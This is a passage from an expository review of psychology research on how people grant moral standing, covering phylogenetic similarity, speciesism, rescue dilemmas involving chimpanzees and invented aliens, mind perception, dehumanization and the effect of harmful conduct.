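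A species' score is the probability that raters choose it over another species selected at random. The researchers compared these scores with divergence time, which is how long ago the species last shared an ancestor with humans. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12, and compassion scores from 0.79 to 0.08. Both fell as divergence time increased, then levelled off at roughly 611 million years for empathy (95% confidence interval 518 to 703 million) and 565 million years for compassion (413 to 797 million). Neither curve dropped suddenly where people often draw ethical lines, such as between land vertebrates and fish or between animals and plants.

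Raters cannot see ancestry in a photograph, and appearance can be a poor guide to it. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, looks much more like a trout than a person but is more closely related to people. Miralles and colleagues suggest that raters respond to visible features they recognize from humans, which our relatives tend to share. Plants and jellyfish have no head or front end, so raters have little to recognize. Starfish and their relatives are more closely related to humans than plants and jellyfish are, but they have lost the left-right symmetry that most animals share. Raters' empathy for this group was as low as for organisms without heads, which is good evidence that they respond to resemblance rather than ancestry.

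The two scores were closely correlated (*r* = .87), with a few exceptions. The tick received much less compassion than its empathy score would predict, and the oak much more. Fear of parasites might explain the tick's result, but the great white shark is dangerous too and scored fairly well.

The scores show only a ranking. One organism wins each pair and the other loses, so the average score has to be 0.5 whether raters care about all 52 species or almost none.

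### Appearance and human descriptions

Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, names faces, eyes, voices and movements as the resemblances that matter. He also points to culture, since pets and the animals in children's stories and media images are mostly mammals. Some of the apparent effect of resemblance may therefore be familiarity. He adds that people often feel more compassion after learning about the intelligence of octopuses or the parental care of fish. Learning these facts doesn't make the animals look more human, so likeness in mind or behaviour can apparently make up for a strange body.

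People can also make an animal seem more human by how they describe it. Attributing human characteristics to nonhumans is called anthropomorphism. Dehumanizing language often accompanies the mistreatment of people, so Butterfield (2012), in *Mangy mutt or furry friend*, predicted that humanizing language would encourage kindness to animals, and concluded that anthropomorphism promotes animal welfare. Earlier studies had found that people who attribute human characteristics to animals are less willing to eat them. That correlation is harder to interpret, because someone who wants to keep eating pork has a reason not to see pigs as human-like.

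### Which way the comparison runs

Stressing what humans and animals have in common does not always help animals. A television advertisement for the Australian meat industry showed the actor Sam Neill dancing with an orangutan and saying that humans eat red meat by instinct. *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) uses the advertisement to introduce the hypothesis that moral concern depends on whether people liken animals to humans or humans to animals.

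In the first study, 36 Australian students wrote about how humans and animals are similar, then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. About half mainly described animals as human-like, and they marked 20.4 animals on average, compared with 14.1 for those who described humans as animal-like. But the students chose their own approach, so those who already cared about animals may have been the ones who described them as human-like.

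The second study randomly assigned students to read one of two editorials. Those who read that animals are like humans included an average of 15.0 animals, against 10.1 for those who read that humans are like animals (*p* = .019). But the texts also differed in content. The first credited animals with making choices and understanding abstract concepts, while the second described human behaviour as driven by hunger and lust. The researchers also excluded two participants from the second group as outliers for including more than 23 animals each. Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations with those two restored gives a *p*-value of at least .07, so the result depends on their exclusion.

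The third study, with 109 Canadian students, is the most convincing. It varied only the essay question. Some students answered "What makes animals similar to humans?", others answered "What makes humans similar to animals?", and a control group compared telephones with computers.

| Essay topic | Animals included | Support for using animals (1 to 5) | Concern for human minorities (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
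| Animals similar to humans | 14.60 | 2.15 | 82.75 |
| Humans similar to animals | 10.71 | 2.61 | 71.36 |
| Telephones similar to computers | 10.86 | 2.54 | 76.97 |

Participants who likened animals to humans had wider moral circles than a control group who wrote about telephones, while those who likened humans to animals did not differ from the control group. The results for human minorities, such as Muslims and immigrants, are less clear. Participants who likened animals to humans showed significantly more concern for these minorities than those who likened humans to animals, but not significantly more than the control group. The researchers therefore did not show that thinking of animals as human-like raises concern for other people above its usual level.

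Bastian and colleagues explain the effect with the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity. When people judge how similar *a* is to *b*, they count the features the two share and subtract the features that only one of them has, giving more weight to those that only *a* has:

similarity of *a* to *b* = shared − α(only *a*) − β(only *b*), where α > β.

Suppose a judge knows ten features of humans and six of cows, and five are shared. Let α, the weight on features that only the first being has, be 1, and let β, the weight on features that only the second has, be 0.5. The similarity of cows to humans is then 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, while the similarity of humans to cows is 5 − 5 − 0.5 = −0.5. The order matters because people know more about humans and so can think of more features that only humans have.

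The researchers add that seeing animals as human-like draws attention to their capacity to feel, which raises concern for them. Each part of this explanation has some support. In the third study, students who likened animals to humans rated the two as more similar (5.13 out of 7) than students who likened humans to animals did (4.38). In the first two studies, students who saw animals as human-like thought a cow or sheep had more capacity for sensation, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in concern. But the third study did not measure perceived sensation, so only the two weaker studies support the step from similarity to concern.

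The samples were also small. In the third study, the difference between the two animal essays was *d* = 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so the effect could be slight or very large. All three studies used an in-or-out list, which does not record degrees of concern and, as Laham showed, is sensitive to wording.

### The Speciesism Scale

In the 1970s, philosophers introduced the word speciesism, modeled on racism and sexism, for giving a being more or less moral weight solely because of its species. Psychologists use the word to describe an attitude without judging whether it is wrong. *Speciesism in everyday language* distinguishes valuing humans over other animals from valuing companion animals, such as dogs, over other nonhuman animals.

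Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a questionnaire to measure the attitude. They tested 27 statements on 1,108 Americans and kept six, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- Animals always count for less than humans, morally.
- Humans have the right to use animals in any way they want.
- Keeping animals in circuses to entertain people is acceptable.
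- Trading animals like possessions is acceptable.
- Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as a right to life (scored in reverse).
- Performing medical experiments on animals is acceptable even where we would not perform them on any human.

The average score was 3.64, a little below the midpoint. Scores were very stable, with a correlation of .88 when 333 people retook the scale four weeks later. That is well above the figure for the short form of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Statements about vegetarianism formed a separate cluster, so a person can reject circuses and animal trading and still see nothing wrong with eating fish.

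However, the scale does not isolate species as the reason. Someone who thinks animals count for less because they understand less would agree with the first statement, but would presumably change their mind about an animal that understood as much as a person. Finding out how many people would do so requires experiments that vary species and mental capacity separately.

### Equal minds

For *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six such experiments with 1,919 American participants after exclusions. In the first, 250 people read about humans with mental impairments and chimpanzees who solved puzzles together. Some of the humans and some of the chimpanzees had lower mental capacity, with little communication, no self-awareness and no sense of right and wrong. The others had higher capacity, with some language, basic plans and feelings such as grief and guilt. The researchers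 stressed in the instructions that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants then imagined that two individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one.

The second experiment, with 253 people, used higher levels of capacity. Participants read about future technologies that might raise chimpanzees to the human level or above it. The table shows whom participants thought they should save.

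| Experiment | Mental capacity | Human | Either equally right | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human higher | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| First | Both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| First | Both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| First | Chimpanzee higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Second | Human higher | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Second | Equal | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Second | Chimpanzee higher | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

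Most of the preference for saving the human remained when capacities were equal. Participants answered on a seven-point scale on which 4 meant that saving either was equally right, so the distance from 4 shows the strength of the preference. In the second experiment, the average answer leaned towards the human by 1.99 points when the human had the higher capacity, 1.50 points when capacities were equal, and still 0.74 points when the chimpanzee had the higher capacity. About 75% of the preference therefore remained at equal capacities, compared with about 85% in the first experiment.

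Capacity still mattered, and more for animals than for humans. In the second experiment, 61.7% of participants would save the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 51.4% would save the more capable of two humans. Nearly half thought it equally right to save either human.

Many philosophers defend putting humans first in a different way. They argue that an individual's moral standing depends on what is typical of its species, so a human with a severe mental disability has full standing because humans typically reason and plan. To test whether ordinary people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented an extraterrestrial species called Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans typically had human-level minds, and others that they typically had the minds of monkeys, with a few exceptions in each version. An Atlan with a monkey's mind was therefore unusual for its species in the first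 version and typical in the second.

Participants did not treat this Atlan significantly better when Atlans were typically advanced, although they should have if typical capacity mattered. Across the four choices between a human and an Atlan, 55.1% favoured humans when Atlans were typically advanced and 60.2% when they were typically basic. The sample of 559 could have missed a small effect. But a third group chose between humans and monkeys with the same range of capacities, and 85.3% of them favoured the humans. Neither Atlans nor monkeys are human, so membership of the human species cannot explain why monkeys did so much worse.

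### Prejudice, loyalty or real differences

People might favor humans over animals because of a prejudice like racism, because of loyalty to their own group, or because of real differences between humans and animals. The evidence supports these explanations to different degrees and does not entirely rule out any of them.

The best evidence that real differences matter is that mental capacity changed people's choices. In the second experiment, 28.9% of participants would save the chimpanzee when it had the more advanced mind, compared with 1.6% when the human had it. In ordinary life nobody meets a chimpanzee with a human-level mind, so people who put humans first because of their minds behave the same way as people who do so because of their species. Participants may also have doubted that minds described as equal really were. The researchers excluded 41 people from the first experiment for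 rating chimpanzees as less capable than humans of the same level, although including them did not change the pattern.

Animals' supposed lack of mental capacity also explains poorly why people treat some animals better than others. Caviola and colleagues (2018) point out that pigs are at least as clever as dogs, yet people in Western countries eat pigs and take dogs to the vet. People may underestimate pigs, but they give a severely disabled human more weight than a chimpanzee even when they know that the chimpanzee has greater abilities.

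Some people may value human life without thinking about minds. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* notes that people often treat human life as sacred, and that anyone who puts a price on it risks seeming callous. This would explain why equal capacities made so little difference. Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan disagree about whether being human is itself a morally relevant difference.

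The strongest evidence for the prejudice account comes from the Speciesism Scale. Among 242 Americans, scores correlated with sexism (*r* = .41), racism (.32) and homophobia (.17). They also correlated with social dominance orientation (.42), which is support for hierarchy and inequality between groups. After the researchers controlled for that orientation, the correlations fell to .01 for racism and .04 for homophobia, but the correlation with sexism was still .20. This suggests that a general preference for group hierarchy underlies several kinds of prejudice, including prejudice against animals.

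But a correlation of .32 corresponds to only about 10% of the variation between people, so many people who score high on speciesism are not unusually racist. The scale also asks whether humans may use animals however they want, which is close to a direct question about dominance. Even if speciesism resembles racism psychologically, what to conclude from that is a separate, moral question, according to a summary of this research for the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

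If people favour humans out of loyalty to their own kind, they should expect other species to favour theirs, which the other accounts do not predict. Caviola and colleagues told 394 people that an accident had trapped some humans and chimpanzees of comparable ability, and that a rescuer, either human or chimpanzee, had to decide which group to feed. In response, 79% said that a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said that a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. The second figure would also be 79% if people were guided only by loyalty, and about 21% if they were guided only by a belief in human superiority. The observed 60% is about two thirds of the way from 21% to 79%.

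In another experiment, 214 people judged rescue choices involving humans, Atlans and a second extraterrestrial species, the Bredlans, all with human-level minds. When a human had to choose between saving a human and a Bredlan, 48.1% of participants said the rescuer should save the human and 1.0% said the Bredlan. When an Atlan faced the same choice, with no Atlans at risk, 18.2% said the human and 10.0% the Bredlan, and the rest said the rescuer should flip a coin. So the preference for humans mostly disappeared when the rescuer was not human.

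People therefore seem to favor humans over beings with equally advanced minds mostly out of loyalty to their own species, and to a lesser extent because they believe humans are worth more, whoever is judging. People can feel this loyalty without granting other beings less moral standing. Young children also put humans before animals, but much less strongly than adults do, so people probably learn at least part of the preference.

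But loyalty explains the treatment of animals less well. In the last experiment, 249 people considered either Atlans or monkeys described as having the same capacities. Participants rated the two species about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans, but saw the monkeys as much more like animals. When the alternative was a monkey, 81.8% would save a human first, compared with 63.3% when it was an Atlan. If harming the nonhuman was the only way to help a human, 57% would harm the monkey and 35.1% would harm the Atlan. The researchers suggest a specific bias against animals, but call this finding exploratory, partly because participants may find an intelligent monkey harder to imagine than an intelligent alien.

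The questions about harm are the most informative about moral standing, since most people accept that they may help their own family first but not that they may injure a stranger to do so. However, the researchers did not ask participants whether they would harm one human to help another, so it is unclear how much of their willingness to harm a monkey reflects its lower standing and how much reflects a willingness to harm anyone for a good enough reason.

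## Perceived capacity to feel and to think

In their experiments, Caviola and colleagues told participants what each human, chimpanzee or alien could feel and understand. In ordinary life, people have to guess. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to a being, whether or not it has them. A child who comforts a teddy bear, for example, attributes feelings to a toy. People can also fail to perceive a mind that exists. In the 1980s, some surgeons still operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain.

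### Experience and agency

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people rank minds on a single scale or see them as differing in more than one way. They chose thirteen characters, seven of them living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling.

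Visitors to a website compared these characters in all 78 pairs, answering the same question about each pair, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgments, such as which character the visitor liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the thirteen characters and looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two dimensions. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered eleven capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan and act, covered the other seven, led by self-control, morality and memory. Adults scored high on both. God scored high on agency and low on experience, while children and animals showed the opposite pattern.

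The table shows some of the loadings, which are the correlations between each capacity and the two dimensions.

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Hunger clearly belongs to experience and self-control to agency, but consciousness and thought belong to both dimensions almost equally. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance across the 18 capacities, and agency for 8%. A single scale running from no mind to a full human mind would therefore have captured most of the differences between the characters.

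### Sparing from harm and holding responsible

The second dimension is small, but it matters for morality. Respondents judged which character it would be more painful for them to harm, and their answers correlated at .85 with experience but only .26 with agency. When they judged which character would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, the correlations were .22 with experience and .82 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that people see beings that can feel as moral patients and beings that can plan and control themselves as moral agents. Most people would hate to hurt a puppy, for example, but would not think it deserved punishment for hurting someone.

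Gray and colleagues computed these correlations across the thirteen characters, so the estimates are imprecise despite the number of respondents. The 95% confidence interval is about .56 to .95 for the correlation of .85, and about −.34 to .71 for the correlation of .26. Agency could therefore matter a good deal to people's reluctance to harm.

The wording of the question is also a problem, because how painful someone would find it to harm a being depends partly on squeamishness and affection. A person can find it harder to hurt their own dog than a stranger and still believe that the stranger has higher moral standing. Respondents also judged which character they would save from destruction, which is closer to the rescue dilemmas in other research. This judgment correlated with both dimensions, as did liking a character, wanting to make it happy and believing that it had a soul.

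### Two dimensions, three or one

The number of dimensions researchers find depends on how they ask. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, point out that the 2007 survey shows how people rank beings, which may differ from how they divide up the mind. People rank a baby above a robot for both joy and hunger, so the two capacities look alike in the data, even if nobody thinks of them as similar.

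Weisman and colleagues instead had each person rate a single being on 40 capacities. They began with a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what these can do, and researchers can use the disagreements to infer which capacities people group together. For example, if people who think a beetle feels pain also tend to think it gets hungry, but are no more likely than others to think it feels pride, then they probably see pain and hunger as belonging together and pride as separate.

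Four studies produced the same three groups of capacities, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. Body includes hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. Heart includes embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong. Mind includes remembering, seeing, hearing and making choices. Each group combines feelings or perceptions with abilities to act, which the 2007 survey had placed on separate dimensions. The fourth study covered 21 entities, from a stapler to a human adult, so the result does not depend on the beetle and the robot. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey using its original method, they found the same two dimensions it had, which suggests that the difference in method explains the disagreement.

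Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objects that agency combined different kinds of abilities from the start, since memory and recognising emotions have little to do with planning or acting. He also found three dimensions, but divided them differently: feelings; moral judgment and self-control; and dealing with the outside world by perceiving, remembering and communicating.

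Including more beings in a study can also reduce the number of dimensions it finds. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau argue that earlier studies used too narrow a range of beings, and had 270 people judge 40 humans, animals and other things. In their full results, one dimension was enough, running from rocks at the bottom to adult humans at the top. However, they used only a handful of capacities, which left less room for other dimensions to appear.

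Some distinction between feeling and thinking seems to be widespread. Weisman, Legare and colleagues questioned 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu for *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*. In every country, both adults and children distinguished cognitive abilities from bodily sensations.

For moral standing, the number of dimensions matters less than what counts as experience. Pain, guilt and eyesight are all experiences in a broad sense, but people attribute them to different beings. Participants in the 2017 studies readily agreed that robots can see and sense temperatures, and presumably few of them thought it wrong to switch a robot off. A theory that bases moral standing on experience therefore has to specify which experiences count.

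### The claim that morality is about suffering minds

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that people understand every moral wrong through one template, in which an agent intends harm and a patient suffers it. Murder and theft fit this template easily. Violations of sexual or religious purity are harder to fit because they seem to have no victim. The researchers reply that people who condemn these acts perceive someone as suffering, and that the theory requires only this perception. On this view, a being's moral standing depends on whether people can imagine it suffering as a victim, as they can with a dog but not a rock.

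Some of the evidence comes from people who perceive minds in unusual ways. People who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire attributed less experience to adults, children and animals. People with more autistic traits attributed less agency to adults, but no less experience, and adults diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome blamed others unusually harshly for accidents. These findings fit the theory's prediction that perceiving less experience in others goes with callousness and perceiving less agency goes with unusual judgments of responsibility.

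Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, also find it more acceptable to harm someone in a moral dilemma. But their emotions are blunted in general, so they may understand that the victim suffers and not be moved by it. The same could be true of people with psychopathic traits. Their lack of concern could then lead them to report less experience in others, rather than result from perceiving less of it.

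The theory's central claim is difficult to test because Gray, Young and Waytz also propose that people who see one half of the template tend to fill in the other, so that someone who sees a wrong looks for a victim. Suppose a man is disgusted by flag-burning and says it hurts veterans. He may condemn the act because he thinks veterans suffer, or he may think of the veterans because he already condemns it. A survey that finds a perceived victim behind every perceived wrong is compatible with both explanations.

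*Moral typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) adds that people see moral agency and moral patiency as matters of degree. Adults seem more responsible than children and less vulnerable to harm. The paper also proposes that the more someone seems like a moral agent, the less they seem like a moral patient, which would explain why people expect heroes to endure pain well. If this trade-off extended to moral standing in general, making a being seem more intelligent and self-controlled would leave its standing unchanged or even lower it.

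### Whether intelligence counts separately

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer, as Jeremy Bentham held, or on reason, as Immanuel Kant did. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, suggest that the two traditions reflect two parts of ordinary thinking. In a series of experiments, they found evidence that people treat experience and agency as independent cues to moral standing, where agency means the complexity of a being's thought and way of life. If so, people grant a being that thinks in complex ways some standing beyond what they grant it for its capacity to feel pain.

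Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, tested the link outside the Western samples that dominate this research. They surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, perceived sentience, or the capacity for pleasure and pain, was the capacity most strongly related to a being's moral standing. This is the best evidence that the emphasis on feeling is not just Western. The finding is compatible with Sytsma and Machery, because sentience can be the strongest cue without being the only one.

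Most of this evidence is correlational, and a correlation between perceived mind and concern can arise in at least three ways. People may care about dogs because they think dogs feel a lot. Their concern may instead lead them to that belief, just as people with a reason to harm a being, such as meat eaters, may play down its mind. Or a third factor, such as likeness to humans, may produce both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what people believe about a being's mind and see whether their concern changes too.

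In 2016, the psychologists Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan told participants that an animal or an invented alien was more intelligent, and participants then objected more often to eating it. This shows that information about intelligence can raise concern, but not that intelligence matters by itself, because someone who learns that an alien solves puzzles may conclude that it also suffers more deeply.

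The first rescue experiment by Caviola and colleagues reduces this problem because it held the capacity to suffer equal. Higher mental capacity still affected whom participants saved, so something other than suffering must have mattered. It may not have been intelligence alone, because the individuals with higher capacity could also feel grief and guilt. Most participants also put the human first, despite the equal capacity to suffer.

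### Aliens in a fire

In the second experiment of *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues had 212 people read about eight pairs of alien species. The two species in each pair differed in only one detail. In one pair, only one species could tell very similar objects apart, such as two close shades of red. Participants then imagined that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that they could save only one group.

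The group with the special feature always had ten members. The other group grew by one for the next participant if someone saved the ten, and shrank by one if someone saved the other group. Over about a hundred participants, its size hovered around the point where people were evenly divided. The table shows the average number of aliens without the feature that participants valued as much as ten with it.

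| Feature | Equivalent to ten |
|---|---|
| Tells very similar objects apart | 16.20 |
| Learns that a light predicts a treat one second later | 14.63 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.57 |
| Has the same DNA bases as humans | 12.18 |
| Has left and right eyes, not upper and lower | 11.08 |
| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.89 |
| Has two hand-like limbs, not five | 10.07 |
| Hides when caught stealing | 9.72 |

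A participant choosing between two groups of ten might use any difference to break the tie, which could explain numbers slightly above ten. Tie-breaking could not explain 16.20, because that figure requires about half of the participants to let sixteen aliens die to save ten with better eyesight.

The researchers also asked how conscious each species was, without defining the word. The features that raised these ratings most usually also affected rescue choices most, except for the two signs of self-awareness. Participants rated an alien as much more conscious if it recognised itself in a mirror, but this affected their choices less than fine eyesight did. Hiding when caught also raised the ratings but did not improve the alien's chances of rescue, perhaps because the alien in the story was also a thief. The correlation between the ratings and the rescue choices was .73 across all eight features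 and .99 without these two. A preregistered replication with 390 people gave a similar pattern.

Because the descriptions differed in only one respect, these experiments show that the features caused the choices, but not that beliefs about consciousness were the reason. In a further preregistered experiment, Mazor and colleagues found no evidence that human-like biology raises a being's standing by making it seem more conscious. People who save the aliens with human-like DNA may call them more conscious afterwards to justify the choice.

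The results also fit poorly with the view that suffering is what matters, since telling shades of red apart involves neither pleasure nor pain. In an earlier experiment with 50 people, one pair of alien species differed in how finely they could see, and another pair in how rich their feelings were, shown for example by a willingness to put up with cold in exchange for sweeter berries. People valued ten aliens with the richer feelings as much as 12.0 without them, and ten with the finer eyesight as much as 14.4 without it. But the experiment was too short for these numbers to settle. Both species in the pair about feelings also already had good and bad moods, so the experiment tested how much extra feeling adds and left open how people would treat a being that could see and remember but not enjoy or suffer anything. Some philosophers argue that such a being would still have moral standing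 if it was conscious.

The suffering account also has trouble explaining why killing is wrong. If someone painlessly kills a sleeping hermit whom nobody will miss, no one suffers, yet almost everyone thinks the hermit was wronged. Counting the hermit's lost future pleasures as the harm would extend the account beyond suffering. In a dissertation that tests the mind-perception account, LaTourelle argues that it cannot explain people's intuitions about unjustified killing at all. A being's perceived disposition may matter as well as its mind, and *Cruel nature* argues from four studies that harmfulness is at least as important as feeling or intelligence.

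### Minds denied to people

If people are less willing to harm a being when they perceive its mind, they should find it easier to harm someone whose mind they overlook. In psychology, dehumanization means seeing people as less than human, often by denying them some mental capacities. Gray, Young and Waytz cite a study of American prison staff in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards or support workers did. The executioners may have come to see the inmates this way to live with what they had done, so the study does not show that dehumanization made the killing possible.

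Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske (2006) looked for signs of dehumanization in the brain by scanning ten people as they viewed photographs of members of different social groups. The medial prefrontal cortex is usually active when people think about other people. It responded to photographs of most groups, including elderly people and the rich, but not reliably to those of groups that Americans tend to see as both cold and incompetent, such as homeless people and drug addicts. Photographs of these groups instead activated areas that the researchers associated with disgust and fear. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may perceive these groups as less than human.

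This conclusion goes well beyond the data. The region is active in many tasks, so low activity cannot show what a person believes, including whether they think a homeless man feels pain. Participants may not have been considering what he was thinking. A follow-up by the same researchers supports this reading. Activity rose when participants had to guess what food the person in the photograph would like, so they had probably not ruled out that the person had a mind.

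Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau and two colleagues (2015) used a much more direct method. They showed people the familiar drawing of human evolution, in which a stooping ape becomes an upright man, and asked them to place various groups on it with a slider from 0 to 100. They called low placements blatant dehumanization. On average, their first American sample placed Americans at about 92, Arabs at about 81 and Muslims at about 78. Lower placements predicted support for torture and violent retaliation, even after the researchers controlled for how warmly respondents felt towards the group. Blatant dehumanization of Muslims also rose after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

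The slider measures something that matters, but it is unclear what. A respondent who places Muslims at 60 may believe that Muslims are less evolved, or may know that this is false and use the slider to insult them. Controlling for warmth only partly solves this problem, because contempt is not the same as a lack of warmth. The slider also did not directly measure whether respondents thought members of the group could feel or plan, so a low placement is only indirect evidence that a respondent denies them a mind.

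### Cruelty to victims who can feel

Some critics doubt that dehumanization explains much cruelty. In a 2017 essay for *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that many cruel acts make sense only if the perpetrator recognizes the victim's humanity. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, crowds in Vienna forced Jews to scrub the streets on their knees while onlookers jeered. The crowds wanted to humiliate their victims, which required victims who could feel shame and understand what was being done to them.

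Harriet Over developed this objection in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). She pointed out that propagandists who compare a group to vermin usually also accuse it of treachery, greed or conspiracy, which are human faults. The comparison may therefore express hatred rather than a belief that the group is less than human. Perpetrators often treat their victims as criminals or traitors who deserve to suffer, which means treating them as moral agents.

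Florence Enock, Steven Tipper and Over (2021) tested one version of the dehumanization hypothesis, which holds that people subtly deny out-groups the emotions that only humans have. A supporter of one political party might doubt that its opponents feel much compassion but readily believe that they feel spite, which is also distinctively human. Researchers who asked mostly about admirable emotions would then mistake dislike for dehumanization. In thirteen experiments with 1,690 people, Enock and colleagues also asked about antisocial emotions. Participants attributed fewer prosocial emotions to out-groups but more antisocial ones, and did not deny them human emotions overall. This is strong evidence against the subtle version, though it bears less on people who openly place a group near the apes.

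The two sides may be describing different kinds of violence. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) distinguished harming people for gain from harming them because they seem to deserve it. When the researchers described strangers in dehumanizing language, participants became more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them for immoral behaviour. In surveys, people who attributed less mind to the victims also supported sweatshop labour more, but not capital punishment. People have a reason to ignore a victim's pain when they profit from causing it, but wanting to punish someone gives them a reason to believe the pain is real. These studies measured hypothetical choices and attitudes, and few participants are likely to have had any experience of serious violence.

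Both patterns can occur in the same persecution. Alexander Landry and two colleagues (2022) analysed the words for mental states in Nazi propaganda. References to Jews' mental experiences declined in the years before the Holocaust, as the dehumanization hypothesis predicts. After the Holocaust began, propagandists portrayed Jews as more capable of planning and intention. Word counts cannot show what readers believed, but the propaganda seems to have presented Jews as having less experience and more agency, so that their pain would matter less and they would seem more to blame.

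Weisman and colleagues suggest that people can dehumanize others by exaggerating some of their capacities as well as by denying them. Someone can portray an enemy as a cold machine that thinks but has no emotions, or as a beast with bodily sensations and little else. Both portrayals leave the enemy with some mental capacities, so it is hard to say that perceiving a mind, in general, protects anyone.

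Perceiving a mind probably removes one cause of harm, which is not realising that there is anyone to hurt. Most surgeons who learned that newborns feel pain would need no further persuasion to use an anaesthetic. But a torturer can use the same knowledge to choose how to hurt someone. Knowing that a being can suffer also cannot make an indifferent person care, or stop someone from deciding that another being's interests come first. And when people believe that someone has done something terrible, knowing that this individual can suffer may even become a reason to hurt them.

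## Conduct, closeness and usefulness to the judge

Respondents to the Moral Expansiveness Scale ranked murderers, terrorists and child molesters last, below plants, though few people would deny that murderers can feel pain as well as anyone. They were apparently responding to what these people had done. Conduct, closeness to the judge and usefulness to the judge are all cues that depend on how a being relates to others, including the judge. A judge who relies on any of them can give very different weight to two beings with identical minds.

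### Harmful animals

Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin ran the four studies in *Cruel nature* to test whether harmfulness affects moral standing independently of the capacities to feel and think. All four were online surveys of Americans about nonhuman targets. In the first, respondents rated photographs of wild and domesticated animals. Dangerous animals differ from harmless ones in many other ways, so the second used an invented alien species whose traits the researchers could choose. In both studies, respondents gave harmful beings lower moral standing, independently of how much those beings seemed able to feel or think. Intelligence and the capacity to feel, which earlier theories had treated as separate, were closely correlated.

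The third study, about a stray dog in the respondent's neighbourhood, separated a harmful disposition from the ability to act on it. The dog lost standing mainly because of its disposition. If respondents had cared only about safety, they should have taken ability into account too, since a vicious dog with no teeth is little threat. They seem to have judged the dog's character, although few people think a dog can do wrong in the way an adult human can.

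According to the fourth study, the loss of standing mainly reflected concern for human welfare. An animal hostile to people should therefore lose more standing than one hostile only to other animals, even if their victims suffer equally. A judge who objected only to cruelty would have no reason to treat the two animals differently.

The researchers measured standing partly by asking how far a being deserves protection from harm, so there is another way to read these results. Someone might think a venomous snake's pain matters as much as a rabbit's and still rate the snake lower, because protecting it would put people at risk.

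### Harmful people

In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) adapted these questions for humans. In their first experiment, 60 Americans read about a 23-year-old man called John. Some read that he mugs people at night, often injuring them, and cheats on his girlfriend, some that he works in retail, and some that he spends his nights giving people food and shelter and is loyal to his girlfriend. The table shows each target's average moral standing, on a scale from 1 to 7, in this experiment and two later ones with 90 and 98 people.

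| Experiment | Target | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| John | Mugger | 4.02 |
| John | Retail worker | 5.89 |
| John | Charity volunteer | 6.12 |
| David | Harmful, with likeable traits | 4.46 |
| David | Neither harmful nor helpful, likeable | 6.03 |
| David | Helpful, unlikeable | 6.06 |
| Cigarette company | Cigarettes with a higher risk of lung cancer | 4.07 |
| Cigarette company | Risk not mentioned | 4.96 |
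| Cigarette company | Cigarettes with a lower risk of lung cancer | 4.81 |

The mugger scored 1.87 points below the retail worker, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The estimate is rough because only about twenty people read each version, but the effect is large. The charity volunteer did not score significantly higher than the retail worker. Bad conduct therefore seems to lower a person's standing more than good conduct raises it, though the retail worker was already so near the top of the scale that the volunteer had little room to score higher.

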